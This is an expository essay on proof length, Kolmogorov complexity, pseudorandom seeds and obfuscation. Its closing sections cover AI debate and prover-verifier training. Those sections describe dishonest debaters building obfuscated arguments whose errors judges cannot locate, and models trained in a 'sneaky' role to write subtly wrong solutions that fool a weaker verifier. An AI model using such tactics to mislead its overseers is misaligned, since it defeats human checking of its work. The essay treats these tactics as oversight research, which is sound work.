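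Researchers have therefore asked whether a computer could efficiently find a proof close to the shortest. Their negative answers usually assume that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

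*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) summarises two results that Alekhnovich and colleagues proved about resolution. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a refutation within any constant factor of the shortest, however large the factor. Under the stronger assumption that some NP problems have no small circuits, even with a different circuit for each input size, no efficient algorithm can even estimate the shortest length to within any fixed power.

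Neither result ruled out an algorithm that finds a refutation in time proportional to some fixed power of the shortest refutation's length. Such an algorithm would be good enough for many purposes, and a proof method that has one is called *automatable*. Atserias and Müller proved that resolution isn't automatable unless P = NP.

Their proof starts with any set of clauses *F*, each with at most three variables, and quickly converts it into another set, *G*(*F*). Roughly, *G*(*F*) states that *F* has a resolution refutation of a certain length. The two possible cases are very different:

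- If some assignment of true and false satisfies *F*, then *G*(*F*) has a short refutation. The assignment must make every line of the supposed refutation of *F* true, but the last line is a contradiction and can't be true.
- If no assignment satisfies *F*, then *G*(*F*) has no short refutation. Any refutation it does have is exponentially long.

In round figures, if *G*(*F*) has size 10,000, the short refutation would have 10,000 lines and the long one more than 2¹⁰⁰. An algorithm that reliably found short refutations would therefore reveal whether *F* has a solution. Deciding that is one of the hardest problems in NP, so an efficient algorithm for it would make P equal NP.

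Allowing definitions doesn't seem to make the search easy. Atserias and Müller cite a proof by Krajíček and Pudlák that a strong system with an extension rule is not automatable if the RSA encryption method is secure. Less is known about some systems between that one and resolution. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) is about one of them, and nobody yet knows whether automating it for sets of clauses is as hard as it is for resolution.

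Mertz and colleagues derived a further limit on automating resolution from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve formulas made of three-variable clauses grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in 2026, so the limit has lost its support. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) analyses the method. Atserias and Müller's theorem still has its support, because a somewhat faster exponential algorithm is far too slow to make P equal to NP. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page that tracks such problems, still listed P versus NP as open on 5 December.

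### When a sender blames the theorem

A short proof can therefore exist in a language the receiver reads even when no efficient general method would lead the sender to it. Under the test, such a proof exists but isn't available, so a sender who fails to supply it isn't obfuscating.

These results, however, are about methods that must work for every set of clauses, and they don't show that any particular theorem is difficult. So a sender can't cite P ≠ NP as a reason for not looking for a shorter proof. In *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (2026), Kumar and Volk describe a successful search. Despite considerable effort, they could not follow an AI-written proof about how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal *x*₁ⁿ + … + *x*ₙⁿ. Working through parts of it with ChatGPT Astra led to the outline of a short, almost self-contained proof of a similar result.

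A sender may also have created the difficulty. Someone who picks a set of clauses *F* with a known solution and converts it into *G*(*F*) knows how to write the short refutation. If they sent a longer one instead, the receiver might have no practical way to discover that the short one existed. Sending the longer one would still be obfuscation, because the short one was available to the sender.

An honest sender has the opposite problem, because it is very hard to prove that no short proof exists. Haken's theorem does this for resolution, but nobody has a comparable result for many stronger proof systems. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system as any efficient procedure for checking proofs of logical formulas. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* explains that every such system has true formulas without short proofs if and only if NP differs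 from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. Proving that NP differs from coNP would also prove P ≠ NP, so nobody can currently show that every proof system has such formulas.

Senders who say a proof is long because the theorem requires it can usually offer only weaker evidence, such as how long they looked for a shorter proof and what tools they used. After the short proofs of September 2026, a search without a capable AI system should count as weaker evidence than it would have in 2016.

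## Incompressible data and short descriptions that cannot be found

Like the sender of a long proof, a sender of raw data can excuse its length by claiming that nothing shorter has the same content. Suppose a laboratory sends a colleague a file of a billion bits and the colleague complains about its size. If a short program could print the whole file, the laboratory could send that instead, and the colleague could run it to recover every bit. Otherwise, the laboratory has nothing shorter to send.

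*Kolmogorov complexity* gives this excuse an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. The results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because the program has to list them. K measures only length, and the shortest version of the Riemann proof was not the easiest to read. But length accounts for most of the work when a receiver has to copy, store or memorise the data.

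K depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes K by at most a constant. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains this by comparing it to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that comes with its own decompression program. Suppose the shortest program for *x* in language A has 5,000 bits, and an interpreter for A written in language B has 800 bits. The interpreter followed by the program is a B program of 5,800 bits that prints *x*. The same interpreter works for every *x*, so complexity in B is never more than 800 bits above complexity in A.

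An extra 800 bits hardly matter when describing a file of a billion bits, but they are eight times the length of a 100-bit string. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 article, Kolmogorov (1968) expected complexity estimates in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He therefore thought the complexity of *War and Peace* was well defined for practical purposes, but that it was meaningless to ask how much information 0110 contains about 1100.

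### Most strings cannot be shortened

Most strings, like the 1,000 random digits that the receiver had to memorise, have no much shorter description, because there are too few short programs. A program is itself a string of bits, so we can count the short ones. A program that shortens a string of *n* bits by more than *k* bits must have fewer than *n* − *k* bits. There is one program with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on, for a total of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 programs with fewer than *n* − *k* bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ strings with *n* bits can be shortened by more than *k* bits.

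There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than ten bits, about the space three decimal digits take up, has at most 989 bits. There are 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 such programs, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by that much.

Shen gives the example of a program advertised as compressing every sufficiently long file to at most 90 percent of its size. Such a program cannot work. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 1,000 bits, for example, but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ possible compressed versions, so many files would share a compressed version and the decompression program could restore only one of them. Ordinary compression software works because texts and photographs are full of patterns, so they are among the rare strings that have shorter descriptions.

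### Why no program can compute K

The laboratory's colleague wants to know whether the billion-bit file is one of the rare ones. No program can answer that question for every file. The usual proof relies on Berry's paradox, which *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010) presents using the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". The phrase has ten words, so if it defines a number, it defines one that no phrase of under eleven words can define.

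The trouble with the English phrase is that "definable" is vague. The proof replaces it with "printable by a short program":

1. Suppose that a program of 50,000 bits could compute K(*x*) for every string *x*.
2. Write a search program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity of at least 1,000,000.
3. The search must succeed, because there are only finitely many programs with fewer than 1,000,000 bits and they can print only finitely many strings.
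4. The search program contains the 50,000-bit program, the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write, and perhaps 2,000 bits of other instructions. That makes 52,020 bits.
5. A program of 52,020 bits would therefore print a string that no program with fewer than 1,000,000 bits can print.

This is a contradiction, so the program in step 1 cannot exist. Making that program longer would not help. If it had ten million bits, we could search for a complexity of a billion, a number that takes only 30 bits to write.

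It may seem that a computer could simply run every shorter program and see which ones print *x*. But some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify them. (The search for a shortest proof does not have this problem, because checking a text always comes to an end.)

A computer can still approach K(*x*) from above. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes running every program up to about the length of *x* for a limited number of steps, noting the length of the shortest one that has printed *x*, and then raising the limit. This length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(*x*), but nobody can tell in general when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print *x*. No similar method works from below. Shen proves that any computable lower bound on complexity stays under some fixed ceiling, however complex the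 strings become.

Vitányi also reports a partial solution, an algorithm that takes *x* and produces a list of candidates certain to include a description within a constant number of bits of the shortest. The list grows only as the square of the length of *x*, but for a million-bit string that is still on the order of a trillion candidates. A user could run them all and keep those that print *x*, but would not know whether a shorter candidate that was still running would eventually print *x* too.

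### Chaitin's theorem

Even without a general method, a sender might hope to prove that one particular file is incompressible. Chaitin (1971), in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, showed that this is almost never possible. In terms of K, the theorem is that every consistent formal system with enough basic arithmetic has a constant L such that the system cannot prove K(*x*) > L for any string *x*. (Chaitin's original version counted the states of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, instead of the bits of a program.)

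The proof uses another search program, which goes through all the proofs in the system in order, stops at the first proof that some string has a complexity above 1,000,000, and prints that string. Suppose the instructions take 50,000 bits and the number 1,000,000 takes 20. If the search succeeded, a program of 50,020 bits would have printed the string, so the string's complexity would be at most 50,020 and the system would have proved a false statement.

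A consistent system can't make that mistake. If the complexity of *x* is at most 1,000,000, some program of that length or less prints *x*. The program's run could be written out step by step as a proof in the system that it prints *x*, which would contradict the proof that the complexity of *x* is above 1,000,000. So the search never succeeds, and the system has no proof that any string has a complexity above 1,000,000. The same argument works for any threshold comfortably above 50,020.

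Estimates of L vary with the details. Shen gives a rough figure of at most 100,000 for most natural choices, while Finzi and colleagues cite a few thousand on typical machines. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, since the chance that it does not is less than 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. But if Shen's figure is right, neither formal arithmetic nor standard set theory can prove that the string's complexity is that high.

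Stronger axioms do not reliably raise the limit. Chaitin took L to reflect how much information the axioms contain, and compared proving too much complexity to deriving a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, showed that L instead reflects an arbitrary choice of how to number the programs. For any formal system, some acceptable numbering makes L zero. Under the numbering that makes L zero for set theory, set theory can certify no more complexity than elementary arithmetic can.

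A sender could add the claim "this file has a complexity above a billion" as a new axiom, but only a reader who already believed the claim would accept it, and it would help little with other files. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, notes that any fixed system that proves only truths can certify only finitely many sufficiently strong claims of this kind, although almost all long strings satisfy them. Monroe also conjectures that a system would need exponentially long proofs just to show that such an axiom leads to no contradiction within a given number of symbols. If so, a true axiom about one random string would not make the proofs much shorter for an unrelated string.

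### What an accuser and a sender can prove

An accuser who has a short program that outputs the sender's file can prove that a shorter description exists by running the program in front of a judge. The sender can almost never prove that no shorter description exists, because a failed search doesn't rule one out.

A rule requiring the shortest possible description would therefore be unworkable, because no sender could reliably find it. A sender who found it by luck could not prove it was the shortest, and no judge could confirm that a sender with a long file had complied.

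The cheapest-available-presentation test avoids this difficulty because it depends only on which presentations the sender had, or could have made using at most *k* in extra resources. A judge can settle this with ordinary evidence about the sender's records, tools and budget. If *k* is an hour's work, the judge can ask what a competent person would have tried in an hour. An accuser who produces a short program still has to show that the sender could have found it.

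One obvious test is to run ordinary compression software on the file. If the file shrinks, a shorter description can be found in seconds. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive. Vitányi argues that a good compressor gets close to K on natural data, assuming that such data contain mostly the kinds of pattern compressors are designed to detect. That seems reasonable for photographs or weather records. But a compressor will find no pattern in the digits of π, which a short program can print, and it will also miss patterns that someone has deliberately hidden.

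An honest sender can offer better evidence by showing where the data came from. The physicist Charles Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, notes that although nobody can prove that a particular string is random, one can prove that coin tossing produces random strings with high probability. A sender who tosses the coins in front of witnesses therefore gives them a very good reason to believe that the resulting file has no short description.

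### A gigabyte from a 128-bit seed

The origin of a file matters most when it comes from a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that expands a short random string, the *seed*, into a much longer one that looks random. Finzi and colleagues describe the generator in Jax, a numerical computing library. This generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. With a 128-bit seed and a cipher that produces 128 bits at a time, 62.5 million encryptions fill a gigabyte (eight billion bits).

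Suppose a sender makes a gigabyte this way and must give a receiver an exact copy. Over a connection of one million bits per second, sending the file takes about two and a quarter hours. Sending the seed and a 10,000-byte generator program takes less than a tenth of a second, and an ordinary computer can then rebuild the file in seconds. The sender already has both. Under the test, sending only the full file is obfuscating for any *r* up to about two hours, even if *k* is close to zero.

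Suppose the receiver, who has never heard of the seed, passes the gigabyte on to somebody else. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take around 10¹⁹ years. A short description exists, but this second sender has no practical way to find it, so forwarding the full file is not obfuscation. The first sender did obfuscate, even though both sent the same data.

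If the generator is secure, the second sender can't discover that there is a seed. By definition, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a secure generator's output from a truly random string with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi and colleagues prove that, on average, the best efficient predictive model needs almost as many bits to record the generator's output as the output contains, and learns almost no structure from it. Someone with the seed can describe the same output in as many bits as the seed has, plus a constant.

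If the seed leaks, running the generator once will show that the first sender's file came from it. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are 2 to the power of eight billion possible gigabyte files and only 2¹²⁸ of them come from a seed. But a sender who really did toss coins has no similar way to prove that there was no seed. The data look the same in both cases, so a judge would have to examine the sender's computer or ask witnesses how the file was made.

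The length of a secret key also affects whether encryption counts as obfuscating or withholding, since the test compares content by what a reader with unlimited time could extract. Muchnik (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity and cryptography*, studies messages that let one receiver recover a text *b* using a string *a* that only that receiver knows. Because *a* and the message together determine *b*, the information about *b* that anyone else who sees the message lacks is at most the complexity of *a*. If *a* is a 128-bit key and *b* is a gigabyte of company records, an outsider lacks at most about 128 bits. With unlimited time, the outsider could try every key and would recognise the records when they appeared. The encrypted file therefore has the content, and the difficulty of reading it counts under the test as obfuscation.

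Suppose instead that the key is as long as the records. If the records are 1011 and coin tosses give the key 0110, the sender writes a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. A receiver with the key can reverse this at once. Without the key, all 16 possible records fit the message equally well, since each corresponds to some key. Unlimited time would not help an outsider choose among them, so the sender has withheld the records. Muchnik proves that for any strings *a* and *b* there is a message that leaves the outsider missing nearly as much information as the less complex string contains.

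### Descriptions with a time limit

K(*x*) cannot be computed in general because programs may run for any length of time. *Time-bounded* Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* within *t* steps, where *t* is usually a fixed power of the length of *x*. A computer can calculate it by running each candidate program for at most *t* steps, but a 1,000-bit string has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so this is possible only in principle.

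*Meta-complexity* is the study of how hard it is to measure complexity. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, distinguish between recognising that a short description exists and finding it. An algorithm might correctly report that some 200-bit program prints *x* within a million steps without revealing the program. An accuser would then know that the sender's file was reducible, but the sender still wouldn't have the shorter program to send.

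The seed example depends on Kᵗ being hard to compute. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that Kᵗ is *mildly hard on average* if and only if *one-way functions* exist. The first condition means that every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a small share of long strings, a share that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of their length. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm, given a typical output, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Secure generators and most secret-key cryptography are possible exactly when such functions exist.

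One half of the proof turns a program that reverses functions into a program that computes Kᵗ. It uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for *t* steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could reverse this function could take any string *z* and look for an input that outputs 1 and *z*, then 2 and *z*, and so on. The first input found would contain a shortest program for *z*. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse.

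The other half turns a program that measures Kᵗ into one that distinguishes a generator's output from random data. The gigabyte from the seed has a time-bounded complexity of about 80,000 bits, and a random gigabyte about eight billion, so measuring Kᵗ would tell them apart. But files from a seed are so rare that an algorithm could be wrong about all of them and still have almost perfect average accuracy over all strings. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that stretches its seed only slightly, so that its outputs make up a much larger share of all strings. An algorithm with high enough average accuracy must then be right about many of them.

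Their proof also shows that, for random strings, computing the length of the shortest program is as hard, in this sense, as finding the program. For a random string of 1,000 bits, guessing "1,000" is within about ten bits of the correct length about 999 times in 1,000. An efficient algorithm that did slightly better than such guesses on long strings would break every one-way function.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) notes that researchers have tied one-way functions to many problems about measuring complexity, and looks for a similar link in quantum cryptography. If one-way functions did not exist, all those problems would be easy, no generator would be secure, and the person who forwarded the gigabyte might be able to recover the seed.

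### Short descriptions that are slow to unpack

A sender may also have a short description that takes too long to expand to be useful to someone with limited time. Kolmogorov acknowledged in his original article that his definition ignored this problem. He warned that some very simple programs could produce their objects only through "computations of a thoroughly unreal duration".

Bennett's *logical depth* measures the computation needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. More exactly, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that outputs it in less than time *d* could be shortened by at least *s* bits.

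Suppose a 5,000-bit program takes ten years to generate a gigabyte of scientific results. Another program could quote the results and print them in seconds, but it would be slightly more than eight billion bits long, and nearly all of those bits would be avoidable. Anyone who believed that the results had appeared quickly, by chance, would have to accept almost eight billion bits of coincidence. If every faster program has a similar excess of avoidable bits, the results have a logical depth of ten years.

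A sender who has already done the calculation has the full gigabyte, and sending only the 5,000-bit program would make the receiver wait ten years. In that case the program is obfuscating, even though it is about as short as a description can be. A sender who has only the program is not obfuscating by sending it, because making the full file would take ten years, which is more than any sensible *k* allows. Heule and colleagues' compact certificate for the Pythagorean triples proof had a milder form of this problem.

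Bennett proved that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. A deep file is therefore good evidence that somebody did the long calculation, though the sender may only have received a copy. Random files are shallow because quoting them is quick and is nearly the shortest way to describe them. The generator's output is also shallow, because the seed expands into it in seconds. But its short description is hard to find, and Bennett calls objects with this property *cryptic*.

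| A gigabyte of … | Shortest description | Time to unpack | Can an outsider find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | a few bytes | seconds | yes |
| coin tosses | almost certainly about a gigabyte | seconds | the file itself is about as short as any |
| output from a 128-bit seed | at most about 10,000 bytes | seconds | not if the generator is secure |
| results of the ten-year calculation | at most 625 bytes | ten years | perhaps, by recognising the calculation |

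Between the extremes, a slightly longer description may unpack far faster. Suppose the sender of the scientific results could also supply a million-bit program that stores some intermediate results and finishes in a day. At a million bits a second, the full gigabyte is still the easiest version to use, taking about two and a quarter hours to arrive. At a thousand bits a second, as from a remote field station, the full file would take about 93 days, so the million-bit program would be easiest, at just over a day including the time to run it.

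## Arguments written by AI systems for weaker judges

A person judging a long argument from an AI system may be unable to tell whether a shorter version exists, and the argument may also be wrong. The first problem is similar to receiving a gigabyte of pseudorandom data from someone who is only forwarding it. The sender can't supply the seed behind the data, and the receiver can't check whether there is one.

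In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate*, a method for judging such arguments. Two AI models argue about whether an answer is right, a weaker judge (usually a person) decides who won, and developers use the verdicts to train the models. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function, the second disputes a step that calls a code library, and the first cites the library's manual. The second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up the version number, not read the rest of the code.

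Debaters can narrow a very large argument down to a single step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, arranged as ten parts with ten sections of ten steps each. A critic who knows which step is wrong can lead the judge to it by choosing the part, then the section, then the step. A false argument must have a flaw somewhere, so the hope was that an honest critic could always point it out.

### An error nobody can point to

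*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A debater with a wrong answer could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. In such an *obfuscated argument*, both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

The critic can then do no better than guess, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts it. If one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge has time to check 20, the chance of finding the error is 2 percent. A 95 percent chance would take 950 checks. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, 20 clean checks should raise their confidence that it is sound from 50 percent to only 50.5 percent.

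An honest argument can look the same. If all 1,000 steps are correct and the conclusion needs every one of them, a dishonest critic can say there must be an error somewhere but it is too hard to find. The judge again sees a long argument, a critic who can't point to a flaw, and a series of checks that find no errors.

Under the cheapest-available-presentation test, an honest debater isn't obfuscating if no easier argument is available. The test doesn't cover dishonest debaters, because it applies only to truthful disclosures. But the judge doesn't know which kind of debater wrote the argument, and either kind may be right in saying that it has no easier version.

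Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are hard to find. A *primality test* can show that the number has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater could choose some number X and claim both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a critic who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

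They doubt that this example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a hard search. They had more trouble with the physics questions about icebergs, trains and balls on strings in their debates. A dishonest debater could pick a plausible sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater then argued that the sub-claim was true and supported the answer, and defended the sub-claim with another one chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer was relying on false claims without knowing which ones they were.

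The honest debaters also needed long arguments full of necessary steps, so such arguments are not suspicious in themselves. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the structure filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If a finished argument had 60 claims, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, there would be only a 55 percent chance that all of them were right.

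Experts can also be justifiably confident of a claim they can't prove to a layperson in small steps. Their confidence may rest on concepts that take years to learn, or on having seen many similar cases. A short argument would be no easier to follow for someone who lacks those concepts, and one that spells everything out may be so long that even the expert couldn't find a mistake in it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small or would remain correct unless it had many flaws. If at least 50 steps of the 1,000-step argument had to be wrong for its conclusion to fail, 20 random checks would catch a false conclusion almost two-thirds of the time. *Prover-estimator debate* turns this observation into a requirement. It responded to an obstacle that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls the primary way debate could fail to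 match its ideal result.

### Betting on the estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* defends an answer, and the *estimator* says how likely each of the prover's claims is to be true. Roughly, a round works as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into sub-claims whose answers would settle it.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
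3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen sub-claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

A prover who correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same number. In the last round, the protocol measures that error against the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by the estimator's later estimates, so the estimator also loses points for inconsistency.

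Suppose the prover has broken a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one, says that 90 percent is too low, and asks the person to judge it. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true and the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average the prover gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A prover who knew that all ten sub-claims were true would gain 0.1 every time against the same estimates.

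So the estimator can counter an obfuscated argument without finding the error, by giving probabilities that the prover can't improve on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can always do this with a limited amount of extra computation, but that amount grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round. For ten sub-claims, one factor in their bound is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so rounds have to be small.

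### Which true arguments lose

A dishonest estimator could use the same method to attack a true argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps in the earlier argument are correct and necessary, but the estimator claims that exactly one of them is wrong. It gives the conclusion a 0 percent chance of being true, each of the ten parts 90 percent, each section 99 percent, and each step 99.9 percent. These figures are consistent with one another. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, but its error on any single step is only 0.1 percentage points, so the honest prover gains almost nothing when a person checks one.

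To prevent this, the protocol needs a *stability* condition. A breakdown into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means the conclusion can still be right when some of the answers are wrong.

For example, suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If 17 of them, chosen at random, were wrong, each of the 66 would have a 17 in 66 chance of being wrong and the claim would certainly fail, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies found that the drug worked, one mistake would be enough and ρ would be 50. An argument with ten steps that are all necessary has a ρ of 10.

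If ρ is 4 in every round, an estimator that is completely wrong about the conclusion and stays consistent must be wrong about some sub-claim by at least 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64. An honest prover can follow the largest error down to the final step. Training would then need on the order of 64 debates, rather than 1,000, to give a useful signal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. A prover who knows the right answers and has a stable argument can earn at least a set reward on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can make a prover with the right answer lose but can't raise a dishonest prover's average reward above this limit. It applies only to averages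 over many questions, so a judge may still get a particular one wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project corrected a mistake in the first version's definition of stability. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits the overall probability that each sub-claim's answer changes, whereas the original used conditional probabilities.

The condition excludes a true claim if every breakdown the prover can find and answer is unstable. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean and use the protocol for less exact claims. An unstable argument is a problem when a person has to judge a small sample of its steps, but not when the receiver can check all of it, as Lean's checkers did with the Riemann proof.

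Under this protocol, the judge requires a form of argument in which small mistakes don't matter much, so nobody has to find out whether the prover had an easier argument. This requirement resembles Kuhn's minimum for source code. An honest prover whose only argument is sensitive to small mistakes loses the debate, though the cheapest-available-presentation test would excuse the same prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Their defence is persuasive for a review of drug studies, but some true conclusions may be supported only by such arguments.

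### A proof that the extra questions are necessary

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol by letting the critic object directly to an argument that is too sensitive to error. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the breakdown is too sensitive, or can pick a sub-claim at random for further debate, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure.

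If an argument counts 66 of 99 studies as favourable and its claim of a majority is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random then has at least a 26 percent chance of finding an error, and one who checks ten has at least a 96 percent chance. If the argument counts 50 studies as favourable, as few as one may be wrong, and ten checks would then find it only 20 percent of the time. The critic would do better to object that a single error would overturn the majority.

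This protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee covers each question. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. The number of repetitions needed grows roughly as ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of rounds. If every claim depends on 99 others and this continues for five rounds, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but with a ρ of 4, ρᵈ is only 1,024.

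Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only through questions and answers. If the best breakdown of a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at every step, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a false sub-claim reliably. Like Haken's theorem about resolution, this shows that some difficulty is irreducible for a particular kind of receiver. A judge who could use some known pattern in human judgements might need fewer questions.

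### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure what is lost when a model writes an easier version. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they trained a large language model on grade-school mathematics, with a much smaller model as its judge. In one of the problems, reproduced in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

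Training rewarded the large model, the *prover*, for solutions that the small *verifier* rated as convincing. These had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones, and repeated the process for several rounds. In an early round, a sneaky solution to the problem about Shawna's father claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, another sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly to reach 75. The verifier's initial training in these runs used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

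Kirchner and colleagues also trained the large model by rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on this model's solutions as on those of less heavily trained models. Solutions from the model trained to make them checkable were as easy for people to judge as the starting model's, but that model gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. The people had taken no part in the training, so training the model to write for a weak model seems to have helped people too.

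Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*. A later paper puts it at 20 percentage points, with 60 percent accuracy for the checkable model and 80 percent for the other. The test's *k* could include such a loss, but the models' solutions also differ in content. On 100 problems at those rates, the accurate model must solve at least 20 that the checkable one gets wrong. On those problems, the checkable solution has a different answer, so it isn't an easier version of the correct one, and a patient reader would prefer the difficult solution.

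The experiment covered only one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues also warned that their estimate of the legibility tax might be too high, because the prover's working had to serve as its explanation too. They proposed letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to rewrite the solution for readers.

### Rewriting the answer afterwards

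Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver for accuracy and then kept it fixed. They trained a second model, the *translator*, to turn the solver's work into a solution that a verifier could check, and penalized the translator if it changed the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
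|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained for both | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The last row probably understates how well the usual method can perform. Kim and Lee point out that this model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may be another main cause of its poor result.

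The translations were not tested on people. The solutions reportedly became shorter and more structured in general, but that doesn't establish that they saved anyone time. So far, there is good evidence that a translator can avoid the loss of accuracy, and evidence from a different method that training against a small verifier can help human readers.

A translation may keep the answer but replace the reasoning. If the solver found the father's age by trying numbers until one fitted, the translator could write two multiplications instead. These would help a reader who wants to check the answer but mislead one who wants to know how the solver found it. Whether the translation meets the same-content condition therefore depends on whether the reader was owed a way to check the answer or an account of how the solver found it, as it did for the rewritten editions of the Riemann proof.

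### Short reasoning can be hard to follow

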